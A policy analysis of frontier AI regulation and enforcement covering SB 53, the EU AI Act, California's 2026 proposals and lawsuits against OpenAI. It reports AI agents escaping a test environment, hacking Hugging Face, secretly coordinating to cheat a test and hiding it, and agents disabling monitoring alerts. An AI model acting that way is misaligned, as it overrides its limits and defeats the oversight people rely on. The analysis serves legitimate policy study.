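A legislature that wants less pollution can order every factory to fit a particular filter, or it can limit their emissions. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer examine another option, making each company study its own hazards, plan how to control them and carry out the plan. They consider this most useful when a regulator cannot easily measure results and companies differ too much for one technical rule to suit them all.

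Frontier AI clearly meets the first condition, because nobody can measure a model's chance of causing a catastrophe the way an inspector measures smoke. Developers may not differ much, but their methods change so often that a fixed technical rule has the same problem. The approach therefore addresses part of Anthropic's objection, and the company recommended something similar in August.

Under management-based regulation such as SB 53, a company may plan badly on purpose, and SB 53 sets almost no minimum. Food regulators have dealt with this problem by adding a required result. Under an American rule, juice producers draw up their own safety plans, but the process they choose must reduce the most resistant relevant germ by 99.999 percent. There is no such number for an AI law to use, but it could still require every developer to look for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons,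 give qualified testers enough time and access, and explain why the results justify a release. The developer would choose the tests, and the state could penalise it if no competent tester would defend its search.

Legislators can also let a regulator revise the standards, which reduces the risk of being stuck with a bad one, but only if the regulator acts quickly. If an update takes 18 months, developers may release several new models in that time while still having to follow the old standard. One remedy is to let developers use a different method if they can show that it is at least as good.

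Liability, which Anthropic offered in place of standards, is also a poor substitute for them when the harm would exceed what a developer can pay. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now accepts a version of this point. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he disagrees with people who think liability alone can ensure safety. He wants regulation as well, and he does not want compliance with it to protect developers from lawsuits.

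### The duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the main working example of state-set duties for frontier developers. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

Article 55 of the Act gives the developers of these models four main duties. They must test the model using state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model against theft and tampering. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the European Commission lists the systemic risks as weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks,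 harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The last two go well beyond the risks that SB 53 covers.

The "state of the art" changes, so developers cannot keep using an old test after better ones become available. The term is also vague, and a voluntary code of practice drafted by independent experts supplies much of the detail. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter still writes its own safety plan, but it must define in advance what level of risk it will accept, justify that choice, and not release a model that exceeds that level. The lawyer Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that a developer can also refuse to sign and show that it complies in another way.

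Under SB 53, the company in the invented case could have deleted the power-grid test from its plan the day before release without breaking any promise. But if it also sold the model in Europe, the Commission could still ask whether it had properly assessed the risk of a cyberattack, because the EU AI Act imposes that duty whatever the company's plan says.

The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model and order a developer to reduce a risk. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the office can evaluate models even before their release. In extreme cases, the Commission can restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, according to etailment's German-language article *EU-Kommission* (2026).

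Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, but not that anyone was hurt. A start-up with no sales could be fined up to €15 million, and a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. SB 53, by comparison, caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

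### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers of new models have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, weeks before the Commission gained that power.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers, dates them to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. A company can be fined solely for giving a misleading answer.

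Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, names two of the recipients. The office questioned OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic about a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. It had first examined documents the companies disclosed voluntarily and judged them insufficient.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty may be that its duties apply to models on the European market, and a model that escapes during a company's internal tests may not be on any market yet. If the Act does not cover such models, its strongest powers apply only after one of the most dangerous stages of development.

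The Commission does not appear to have fined any developer, or restricted or recalled any model, under these powers. etailment reports that it is building secure facilities to test the most advanced models itself, so that it does not have to rely on what developers tell it. Europe has therefore shown that a legislature can write such duties and that a regulator can start asking questions under them. The Commission has not yet had to prove in court that a developer's testing fell below the state of the art, which is where Anthropic's objection would apply.

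The EU has also had trouble with immature standards elsewhere in the Act. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027. The Commission had proposed a delay because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready.

### California's November 2026 proposals

In November, California's Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, written in consultation with the state's emergency services office and four outside experts. The agency recommends that the state, rather than companies, set baseline standards for every stage of training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These standards would refer to national and international ones (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous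 OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). Independent organisations licensed by the state would turn the state's standards into tests and check that developers passed.

| | SB 53 | November 2026 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what precautions a developer must take | Mostly the developer | The state sets a minimum |
| Who has to prove their case | The attorney general must prove a breach | The developer must prove that it complies |
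| Loss of control that injures nobody | Usually not reportable | Reportable |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 48 hours |
| Which frontier developers count as large | Those with revenue above $500 million | Also those that invest heavily in AI research, whatever their revenue |
| Emergency power to stop a model | None | State officials could order a shutdown |

Opinion on the reporting deadline has moved a long way since July 2024, when Anthropic asked legislators to replace SB 1047's 72 hours with 15 days. It said a short deadline would distract people who were trying to deal with an incident. SB 53 gave developers the 15 days, but the state now wants a deadline shorter than 72 hours.

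The change in the burden of proof comes from Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, a podcast episode in favour of the proposals. If a developer could not show that it complied, a court could stop it from developing its models further until it could. That would hurt a large developer far more than a $1 million penalty.

British employers already bear a similar burden of proof once a prosecutor has proved that they exposed people to a risk. How harsh this burden would be for AI developers depends on the standard. A developer can easily prove that it hired outside testers and gave them six weeks, but it might never be able to prove that its model will not deceive anyone. A standard requiring such proof would in effect ban the model.

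### Shutdown orders and limits on self-improvement

Under the proposals, every large developer would need a tested plan for shutting its models down. Independent evaluators would check whether the plan would still work if the model resisted or had copied itself elsewhere. In an emergency, the developer would act first. If it could not or would not contain the danger, the state could order a shutdown.

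UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, or of a serious risk that humans would lose control, to issue an emergency order. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court and ask a judge to suspend it in the meantime. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed.

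Such an order is not a penalty, and a developer that had followed every rule could receive one if its model turned out to be dangerous. The state could punish the developer only for ignoring the order or for having failed to prepare for it.

Anthropic's 2024 objection hardly applies here, since the company always accepted action against imminent, catastrophic risks. Speed is a harder problem, because officials might have hours to decide whether the evidence was compelling. A mistaken order could cut off hospitals and businesses that relied on the model, but if officials waited for certainty, the order could come too late. The agency also concedes that it is hard to disable models already running on independent outside servers, according to an Arabic-language article in Al Bayan.

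One proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Developers would report every quarter how they divided their computing power, including the share used by AI systems doing AI research. The state could cap that share if the risk became unacceptable. The agency does not recommend imposing a cap immediately.

A cap would be easier to enforce than a duty to do this research safely, because an inspector could compare two numbers. But the cap would need to define "AI research" carefully. If the definition excluded routine programming, for example, a developer could call almost anything routine programming. Wiblin warns legislators about this kind of relabelling. A cap would also be equally strict for all developers, however closely they supervised their research systems.

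### The bills and their critics

None of this is law. In late November, Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). On December 1 he said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations. He did not name them, but *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) points to two senators with related proposals. Jerry McNerney has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations, and Josh Becker has proposed a bill to regulate the pace of AI development.

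Newsom is unlikely to get his 30 days. The new legislature meets for about two hours on December 7 and then breaks until January 4, when Xavier Becerra replaces him as governor, as the legislative expert Chris Micheli explains in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026). Becerra has promised to put standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority into law, in a statement in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026). Wiblin points out that Becerra's list omits the cap on self-improvement.

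A law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. Legislators could make it effective immediately with a two-thirds vote in both houses. Wolffe reports that a special session would also allow this, but according to Wiblin, a law passed by a simple majority in a special session would take effect about three months after the session ended.

Some critics want the state to move faster. The campaign behind AI Special Session's *Newsom* wants a cap on automated AI research now, because it may be too late to impose one by the time the danger is clear. Anthropic's 2024 argument rested on the opposite fear, that early rules would be wrong.

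Others doubt that the state has the evidence to regulate so strictly. The think tank R Street made this complaint about an earlier order that Newsom signed in 2026. Its *California's AI Contradiction* recalls that he vetoed SB 1047 partly on the grounds that regulation should rest on empirical evidence, and argues that the later order lacked that foundation. The November proposals are less open to this criticism because they followed dozens of incidents in which models escaped test environments. Those incidents are good evidence for rules on containment and reporting, but weaker evidence about how much self-improvement is too much, since nobody has yet observed it running out of control.

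Developers could also sue. Wiblin expects them to argue that the laws violate free speech, that California is regulating conduct beyond its borders, and that a shutdown without a prior hearing denies them due process.

### Whether practice has matured since 2024

Anthropic now wants binding rules. In June 2026, its CEO, Amodei, complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far more slowly than AI. He called transparency laws insufficient and compared the regulation he wanted to the rules for cars, aircraft and drugs, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In August 2024, the company had said that AI was not yet a mature industry like aerospace or cars.

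Anthropic's proposals have since become stricter. In October, a confidential Anthropic draft of a federal bill became public. The draft would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to block a model that posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, thresholds reported in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). In 2024, Anthropic had already accepted action against imminent catastrophes, so the draft was not much of a reversal.

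A bigger change followed in November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside companies, and limits on the speed of development. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s*, the government could block models that failed independent safety tests, and developers would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further. Under such a law, the state would judge safety before anyone was hurt, which Anthropic had opposed.

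In both essays Amodei stresses how fast AI is advancing. That speed is a reason to regulate despite the uncertainty, but it does not reduce the uncertainty, so this change of mind is not proof that the science has matured. Anthropic may also gain from rules that it can meet more easily than its competitors. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, makes a related point about the October draft, that regulated companies tend to set standards they can meet.

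There has been some progress since 2024, when several developers had no published safety plan. Now thezvi says it would be "insane" for a major developer not to test a model before release, or not to have outsiders test it. Regulators also have more to copy, including the EU's code and draft standards from a group called Guidelight, which California's agency cites with approval.

Agreeing that developers should test does not settle what a test result means. In February 2026, OpenAI had no definitive way to measure the autonomy of GPT-5.3-Codex, even though its safety plan depended on the answer. thezvi doubts that any specification for a risk report could stop a determined company from gaming it. He points out that Anthropic already has one safety framework for SB 53 and a separate voluntary policy, and he suspects that developers will write one document for the law and another that they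 take seriously.

The objection of 2024 therefore still holds for some standards and has lost most of its force against others.

| Possible standard | Could a state fairly penalise a breach now? |
|---|---|
| Protect model weights from theft | Mostly yes, because computer security has established methods |
| Report any loss of control within 48 hours | Yes, if the law defines loss of control clearly |
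| Rehearse a shutdown and fix what fails | Yes, because an observer can see whether it worked |
| Have qualified outsiders look for specified dangers before release | Yes, though the state would have to update the list |
| Keep the chance of a catastrophe below a fixed number | No, because nobody can measure it reliably |

The company in the invented case would have broken the fourth of these standards, and the state could have proved it without settling any scientific dispute. Suppose instead that the specialists had taken their six weeks, found that the model could sometimes break into a simulated grid, and disagreed about whether the safeguards were good enough, and that the company had then released the model. To penalise the release, a regulator would have to show that it was unreasonable given the evidence available at the time, which is much the same difficulty that Anthropic described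 in 2024.

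## Lawsuits under nuisance and unfair-competition law

A state can sue over missing safeguards without using an AI statute. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its models' July attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. He relied on the state's 1872 public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which differ in how much has to go wrong before a court can act.

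### Public nuisance

In California, a nuisance is broadly anything that injures health, offends the senses or obstructs the free use of property. It is public if it affects a community or a considerable number of people, according to IBTimes UK, as when a factory's fumes typically drift over a town. The interference must also be substantial and unreasonable, which courts decide by weighing how serious the harm is against the social value of the conduct.

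A public nuisance suit doesn't require that anyone has been hurt. California courts have treated a serious fire hazard as a public nuisance before anything burned, and a judge can order the owner to remove it, a remedy called abatement. But judges are reluctant to stop an activity that only might turn out to be dangerous.

In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held three companies responsible for promoting lead paint for homes decades earlier while knowing it was poisonous. They had to pay into a fund to make homes safe, which would protect children who had not yet been poisoned. But lead paint had already poisoned many other children, so the court did not have to predict whether it was harmful.

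Other courts have read nuisance law more narrowly. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against the opioid maker Johnson & Johnson, refusing to extend nuisance law to the sale of a lawful product. That objection is weaker against a developer whose models escape during testing, because the developer has not sold them and the danger spreads from its own premises, like the factory's fumes.

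### The three branches of the Unfair Competition Law

The UCL protects consumers as well as competitors. It forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, and each of the three words is a separate ground for suing. A court can restrain a company that only "proposes to engage" in such a practice.

A practice is unlawful under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) if it breaks some other law. For example, California requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, but that statute has no enforcement clause, so the Institute for Law & AI expects the state to enforce it through the UCL. If the other law does not require harm, neither does the UCL claim. The attorney general could plausibly use the UCL to seek an injunction enforcing SB 53's duty to follow a safety plan, whereas SB 53's own penalty section provides only for monetary penalties.

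A practice can be unfair without breaking any other law. California courts have not settled on one test for unfairness in consumer cases. Some weigh the harm to victims against the practice's usefulness, some require a conflict with a policy found in legislation, and some use a test like the Federal Trade Commission's, which requires substantial injury. A developer that runs a small risk of catastrophe might therefore win or lose depending on which test the judge chooses.

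A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. The state does not have to show that anyone believed the company or lost money. This makes the fraudulent branch the easiest to use before anyone is harmed, but it applies only to companies that have said something misleading. A claim to take safety seriously is probably too vague to be false, so the state would probably need a specific claim that can be checked, such as a promise to monitor every test.

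The table applies these rules to the invented blackout case, in the version where the company skips its test and nobody is hurt.

| Ground for suing | Could the state win? |
|---|---|
| Public nuisance | Probably not, because without the test it has little evidence that the model is dangerous |
| Unlawful practice | Plausibly, by borrowing SB 53's duty to follow the plan |
| Unfair practice | Uncertain, and it would depend on the court's test |
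| Fraudulent practice | Yes, if the company led the public to believe that the test had taken place |

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models. The models ran as agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, in an environment that was supposed to be closed. Hundreds of them got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. An independent review found that they had exchanged over 70,000 secret messages about how to cheat on the test, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). They also tried to hide what they had done.

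The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it days later. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21.

OpenAI builds safeguards into the models it sells but leaves them out of some experiments. This can be reasonable, because testers can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to try. But then only the closed environment and the people watching it protect outsiders.

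### What California alleges

Bonta argues in the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and knew that its models could be deceptive and destructive. He alleges that OpenAI still tested them in a flawed environment, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. He therefore uses OpenAI's warnings as evidence against it, as SeaWorld's safety precautions were used against SeaWorld in the killer whale case.

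Bonta also alleges that the attack was part of a pattern. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that these are self-reported incidents, not confirmed cyberattacks. In one incident the previous month, an agent hacked into an Australian government health statistics site, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026). In another, agents gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

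OpenAI had told the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. Bonta alleges that these statements were misleading and that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies. He also points to OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, as reported in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

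The suit brings claims under the UCL and for public nuisance. Bonta did not bring a separate claim for SB 53's penalties, and the complaint's title page does not cite that law. He could still argue that a breach of SB 53 was an unlawful practice under the UCL, but the older laws let him sue even without a breach of SB 53. That matters because the attack injured nobody, so it falls outside SB 53's definition of a reportable loss of control.

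California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money or property it gained through unfair competition, and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

In a statement printed in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI said the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that all the major AI developers had found. It said it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI also described most of the incidents it had found as low-severity, with little or no impact, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

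The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has disclosed. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed his office several times.

No ruling on either claim appears to be public as of early December.

### After a near miss, before a catastrophe

Some harm had already occurred when California sued, so a court would not have to decide whether the state can act before any harm occurs. Bonta is more concerned about attacks that have not happened, such as one on a power grid or a hospital. The case therefore tests whether old laws let a state act after a near miss but before a catastrophe.

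One of his arguments is that governments, businesses and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. If a hospital has to buy better defences because a developer cannot contain its agents, the hospital has lost money even if no agent ever attacks it. The argument therefore does not depend on whether a risk is itself a harm. But hospitals already pay to keep human hackers out, so the state would need evidence that OpenAI's tests add to that cost.

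How the court weighs harm against social value will also depend on what it counts on each side. California argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of *unsafe testing*. On that view, OpenAI gains only some time and money from missing safeguards. OpenAI could answer that the tests have great value because they reveal what a model can do before anyone buys it. A ruling that made testing legally riskier than not testing would be perverse, because it would favour the company in the invented case, which could not have had an escape during a test it never ran. An order that dealt only with containment and monitoring would largely avoid this problem.

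Other states have used similar laws against OpenAI, mostly over its chatbot. Florida sued in June for negligence, deceptive trade practices and public nuisance, among other claims, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). In September, Florida asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that eight more states sued on October 14, alleging that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while its design exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks.

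### Why private groups find it harder to sue

Until 2004, almost anyone could sue on behalf of the public under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL). Voters then passed Proposition 64, which limits private suits to people who have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. The attorney general does not have to show any loss. Private plaintiffs cannot collect the UCL's civil penalties.

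This requirement is hard to meet for a group that wants to prevent a catastrophe, because the people it hopes to protect have not lost anything yet. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, faced this problem when it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on September 29. As far as LASST knew, no AI agent had ever hacked it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST says it lost staff time, because it took "dozens of hours" from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the attack.

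*California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) supports that argument. California's Supreme Court held that diverted staff time can count as the injury an organisation needs in order to sue, if the staff were responding to a practice that threatens its existing mission and not preparing the lawsuit. OpenAI may reply that LASST diverted no time, because briefing people about dangerous technology is its ordinary work.

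LASST's suit relies on California's computer crime law, which allows the owner of a hacked computer to sue. Hugging Face is the obvious plaintiff, but it indicated that it would not sue, and in September Nvidia announced an agreement to acquire it. A victim may have commercial reasons not to sue, which is an argument for letting public officials do so instead.

LASST also relies on a new California law that stops a developer from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm", but it must still prove the rest of its case. The part of the computer crime law that LASST cites applies to someone who acts "knowingly", and OpenAI says it did not know about the attack until afterwards. The injunction LASST wants has the same weakness because it would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers through its agents. An escape that nobody at OpenAI noticed might not breach it.

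On November 12 four other non-profits sued five developers. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* names Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund as plaintiffs, and LASST's founder is one of their lawyers. These plaintiffs too will have to show that they lost money or property.

| | California's suit | The four non-profits' suit |
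|---|---|---|
| Defendants | OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX |
| Legal basis | UCL and public nuisance | UCL only |
| Main complaint | OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public | The companies are building systems that nobody can reliably control |
| What the plaintiffs want | An injunction, penalties and the return of profits | An injunction |

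The non-profits cite several incidents, including a false report that an AI model sent to the Philadelphia police. They also cite the companies' own warnings, such as the estimate by Anthropic's Amodei of about a 25 percent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". But their argument makes it hard to find a suitable remedy. If, as they argue, no reliable method of control exists, ordering the companies to use better controls would not be enough, and the court would logically have to order them to stop. A judge is much less likely to halt five companies' work than to make one company secure its test environment.

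### OpenAI's likely defences

OpenAI could argue that there is no settled standard for containing an AI agent, so a court cannot find that the company fell short of one. Its statement that every major developer has the same problem fits this argument, and Anthropic, Meta and Google have reported similar attacks by their own models.

But a whole industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios either, but the court held that this was no excuse because radios were cheap and available. The question for OpenAI would be whether better containment was available in July. According to the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI promised after the attack to provide more isolated test environments and more resources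 for stopping agents that misbehave. This suggests that better containment was available, but California's rules of evidence generally prevent a plaintiff from using later improvements to prove earlier carelessness.

The deception claim largely avoids this dispute. If OpenAI told the public that it monitored its tests constantly but did not, the court can find the statement misleading without deciding how much monitoring a careful developer needs.

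OpenAI could also argue that judges are the wrong people to set technical standards. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), several states used nuisance law to seek limits on power companies' carbon emissions. The US Supreme Court held that Congress had given the Environmental Protection Agency the job of setting such limits, and considered the agency better equipped to do so than individual judges. California courts can also decline to hear a UCL case that would require them to make complex policy.

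The comparison is imperfect because California has no agency that sets safety standards for AI developers. If the court defers, nobody will set them until legislators act on the November proposals. The judge also would not have to design a complete safety programme. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a court could order OpenAI to monitor its agents better and adopt other safeguards. The order would have to be specific to avoid the problem in LabMD. For example, a judge could require an outside expert to try to break out of the test environment before each round of hacking tests, and could easily tell whether OpenAI had complied.

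OpenAI could also argue that a court should not use a general law to punish what legislators chose to leave out of SB 53. They considered loss of control in 2025 and removed damage to property rights from the definition of a reportable incident. California's Supreme Court has held that the UCL cannot override a legislature's decision to permit something, but also that failing to forbid a practice is not the same as permitting it. The SB 53 definition sets which escapes a developer must report, and nothing in it allows a developer's agents to break into another company's computers.

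OpenAI's objection that it was singled out is probably its weakest legal defence. Even when several companies have done the same thing, enforcers can usually choose whom to sue first, unless they choose for an improper reason, such as punishing a company for its political views. Bonta also had an obvious reason to start with OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, called the Hugging Face attack the most severe incident the company had found. The objection is stronger as a policy argument. If only OpenAI has to pay for stronger containment, its competitors can keep running the same tests more cheaply, and the public will still face much of the same danger.

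## How violations are found, and whether enforcement reduces harm

California was able to sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack because the victim noticed it. Hugging Face detected an intruder in its data-processing systems and announced it, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), while OpenAI did not know for days that it had lost control of its models. A skipped test has no victim to notice it, so in the invented blackout case the state can penalise the company only if it learns that the test never took place, and nearly everyone who knows works for the company.

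A penalty also deters companies only to the extent that they expect to be caught. If the state discovers one breach in ten, a $1 million penalty costs a developer an average of $100,000 per breach. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California's law has no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves detection to media reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions.

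| Channel | Who controls the information | Would it reveal the skipped test? |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | The developer | Only if a reader notices that the test is missing |
| Incident reports | The developer | No, because there has been no incident |
| Whistleblowers | Individual employees | Yes, if one is willing to take the risk |
| Subpoenas | The developer, unless a court intervenes | Yes, if the state already suspects something |
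| Inspections | The inspector, as far as access allows | Probably, if the inspector asks for the results |
| Outside audits | The auditor, as far as access allows | Probably, but the state may never hear of it |

### What developers publish and report

Reading published documents is the easiest way to find violations, because anyone can compare a developer's plan with its report on a new model. The Midas Project did this when it accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without promised safeguards. But outsiders can only compare a company's statements with each other, not with what it does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that transparency cannot solve this problem, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. For example, publishing exactly how a developer guards its model weights would help people steal them.

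California's officials see somewhat more than the public does. Every three months, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks they have assessed from using their own models internally (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). However, the developers choose what to include in the summary.

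Incident reports can give the state information it would not have thought to ask for. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* makes this case for Europe's reporting duty, but warns that the duty's usefulness depends on how the law defines a serious incident. This has already been a problem in California, where the state said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

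A wider definition would not help with incidents the developer has missed, because SB 53's deadline starts only on the day the developer discovers the incident. The monitoring duty OpenAI proposed in August would make developers less likely to miss incidents. SB 53 also lets members of the public report incidents to the state, which helps when an outsider notices first.

In *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report on implementing SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues call the law a critical first step but do not think California can yet verify enough. They conclude that the state needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models and must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. It also has to decide how to sort the reports it gets so that officials can quickly identify the few that matter. There will be more reports to sort if legislators widen the definition of an incident,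 since OpenAI alone has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

At least three contributors have a stake in the subject. Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, another author has since joined the office that receives the incident reports, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

### Employees who speak up

Employees can reveal things that no document records, such as why a manager dropped a test. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report catastrophic risks or violations of the law, and lets those employees sue. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed this group. The final law protects people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents.

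An engineer outside the safety team still has some protection, separate from SB 53's own. California's Labor Code protects employees who report a suspected violation of law to the government, and skipping a promised test violates SB 53. That protection would be weaker if the company had followed a poor plan exactly and released a dangerous model, because there might be no violation to report. According to CalMatters, the advisers behind the November 2026 proposals want to extend SB 53's protection to contractors and former employees.

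SB 53 protects employees who report to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but its list does not include outside evaluators. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak.

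A developer has good reasons to keep secrets, and there isn't enough public evidence to tell who is right about the dismissals. But employees who cannot tell which conversations are allowed will probably avoid some allowed ones. According to the Associated Press' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders Cheer Trump AI Self-Regulation* (2026), the three researchers posted that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". Many employees also own shares in the company, so a scandal would cost them money even if nobody retaliated.

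### Subpoenas and inspections

A subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony, works best when the state knows what to ask for. A subpoena for the results of the power-grid test would expose the invented company at once, but no investigator would think to issue one without a tip or a suspicious gap in the published report.

Companies can also resist. Attorney General Bonta and OpenAI already disagree about whether OpenAI answered his subpoenas properly. According to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to testify before the New York City Council in October only after it threatened to subpoena them, and SpaceXAI stayed away despite a subpoena. After questioning the four companies that came, the council's speaker concluded that none of them could quantify the risk of a catastrophe.

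A court can enforce a subpoena, but that takes time. David Robinson, who led work on safety at OpenAI until he resigned, told the Associated Press that the gap between generations of models is now "measured in weeks". A company may have replaced a model by the time a judge orders the company to hand over its test records.

Inspectors can check a developer's records at random, without first suspecting a violation. Suppose a developer's plan promises 100 tests and an inspector asks for the results of 20 chosen at random. The inspector has a 20 percent chance of catching the violation if the company skipped one test, and about a 90 percent chance of catching at least one if it skipped ten. Random checks are therefore good at exposing a habit of skipping tests, but they will probably miss a single skipped test, even if it is the one that matters.

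The inspector also needs to know whether the results are any good, since they might come from six weeks of expert work or from a single afternoon's. California has no inspectors of its own, but some companies have promised to invite outsiders in. Anthropic's Amodei pledged in September to embed independent evaluators, and OpenAI's Altman quickly endorsed the idea, CNBC reports. It is still unclear how much these evaluators will see, who will pay them and whom they will report to.

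### California's two audit laws

On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws about auditors of AI companies. One of them, AB 1405, creates a public register of auditors. From January 2029, nobody in California may offer or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Such an audit examines the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, which would seem to include checking a developer against its own SB 53 plan.

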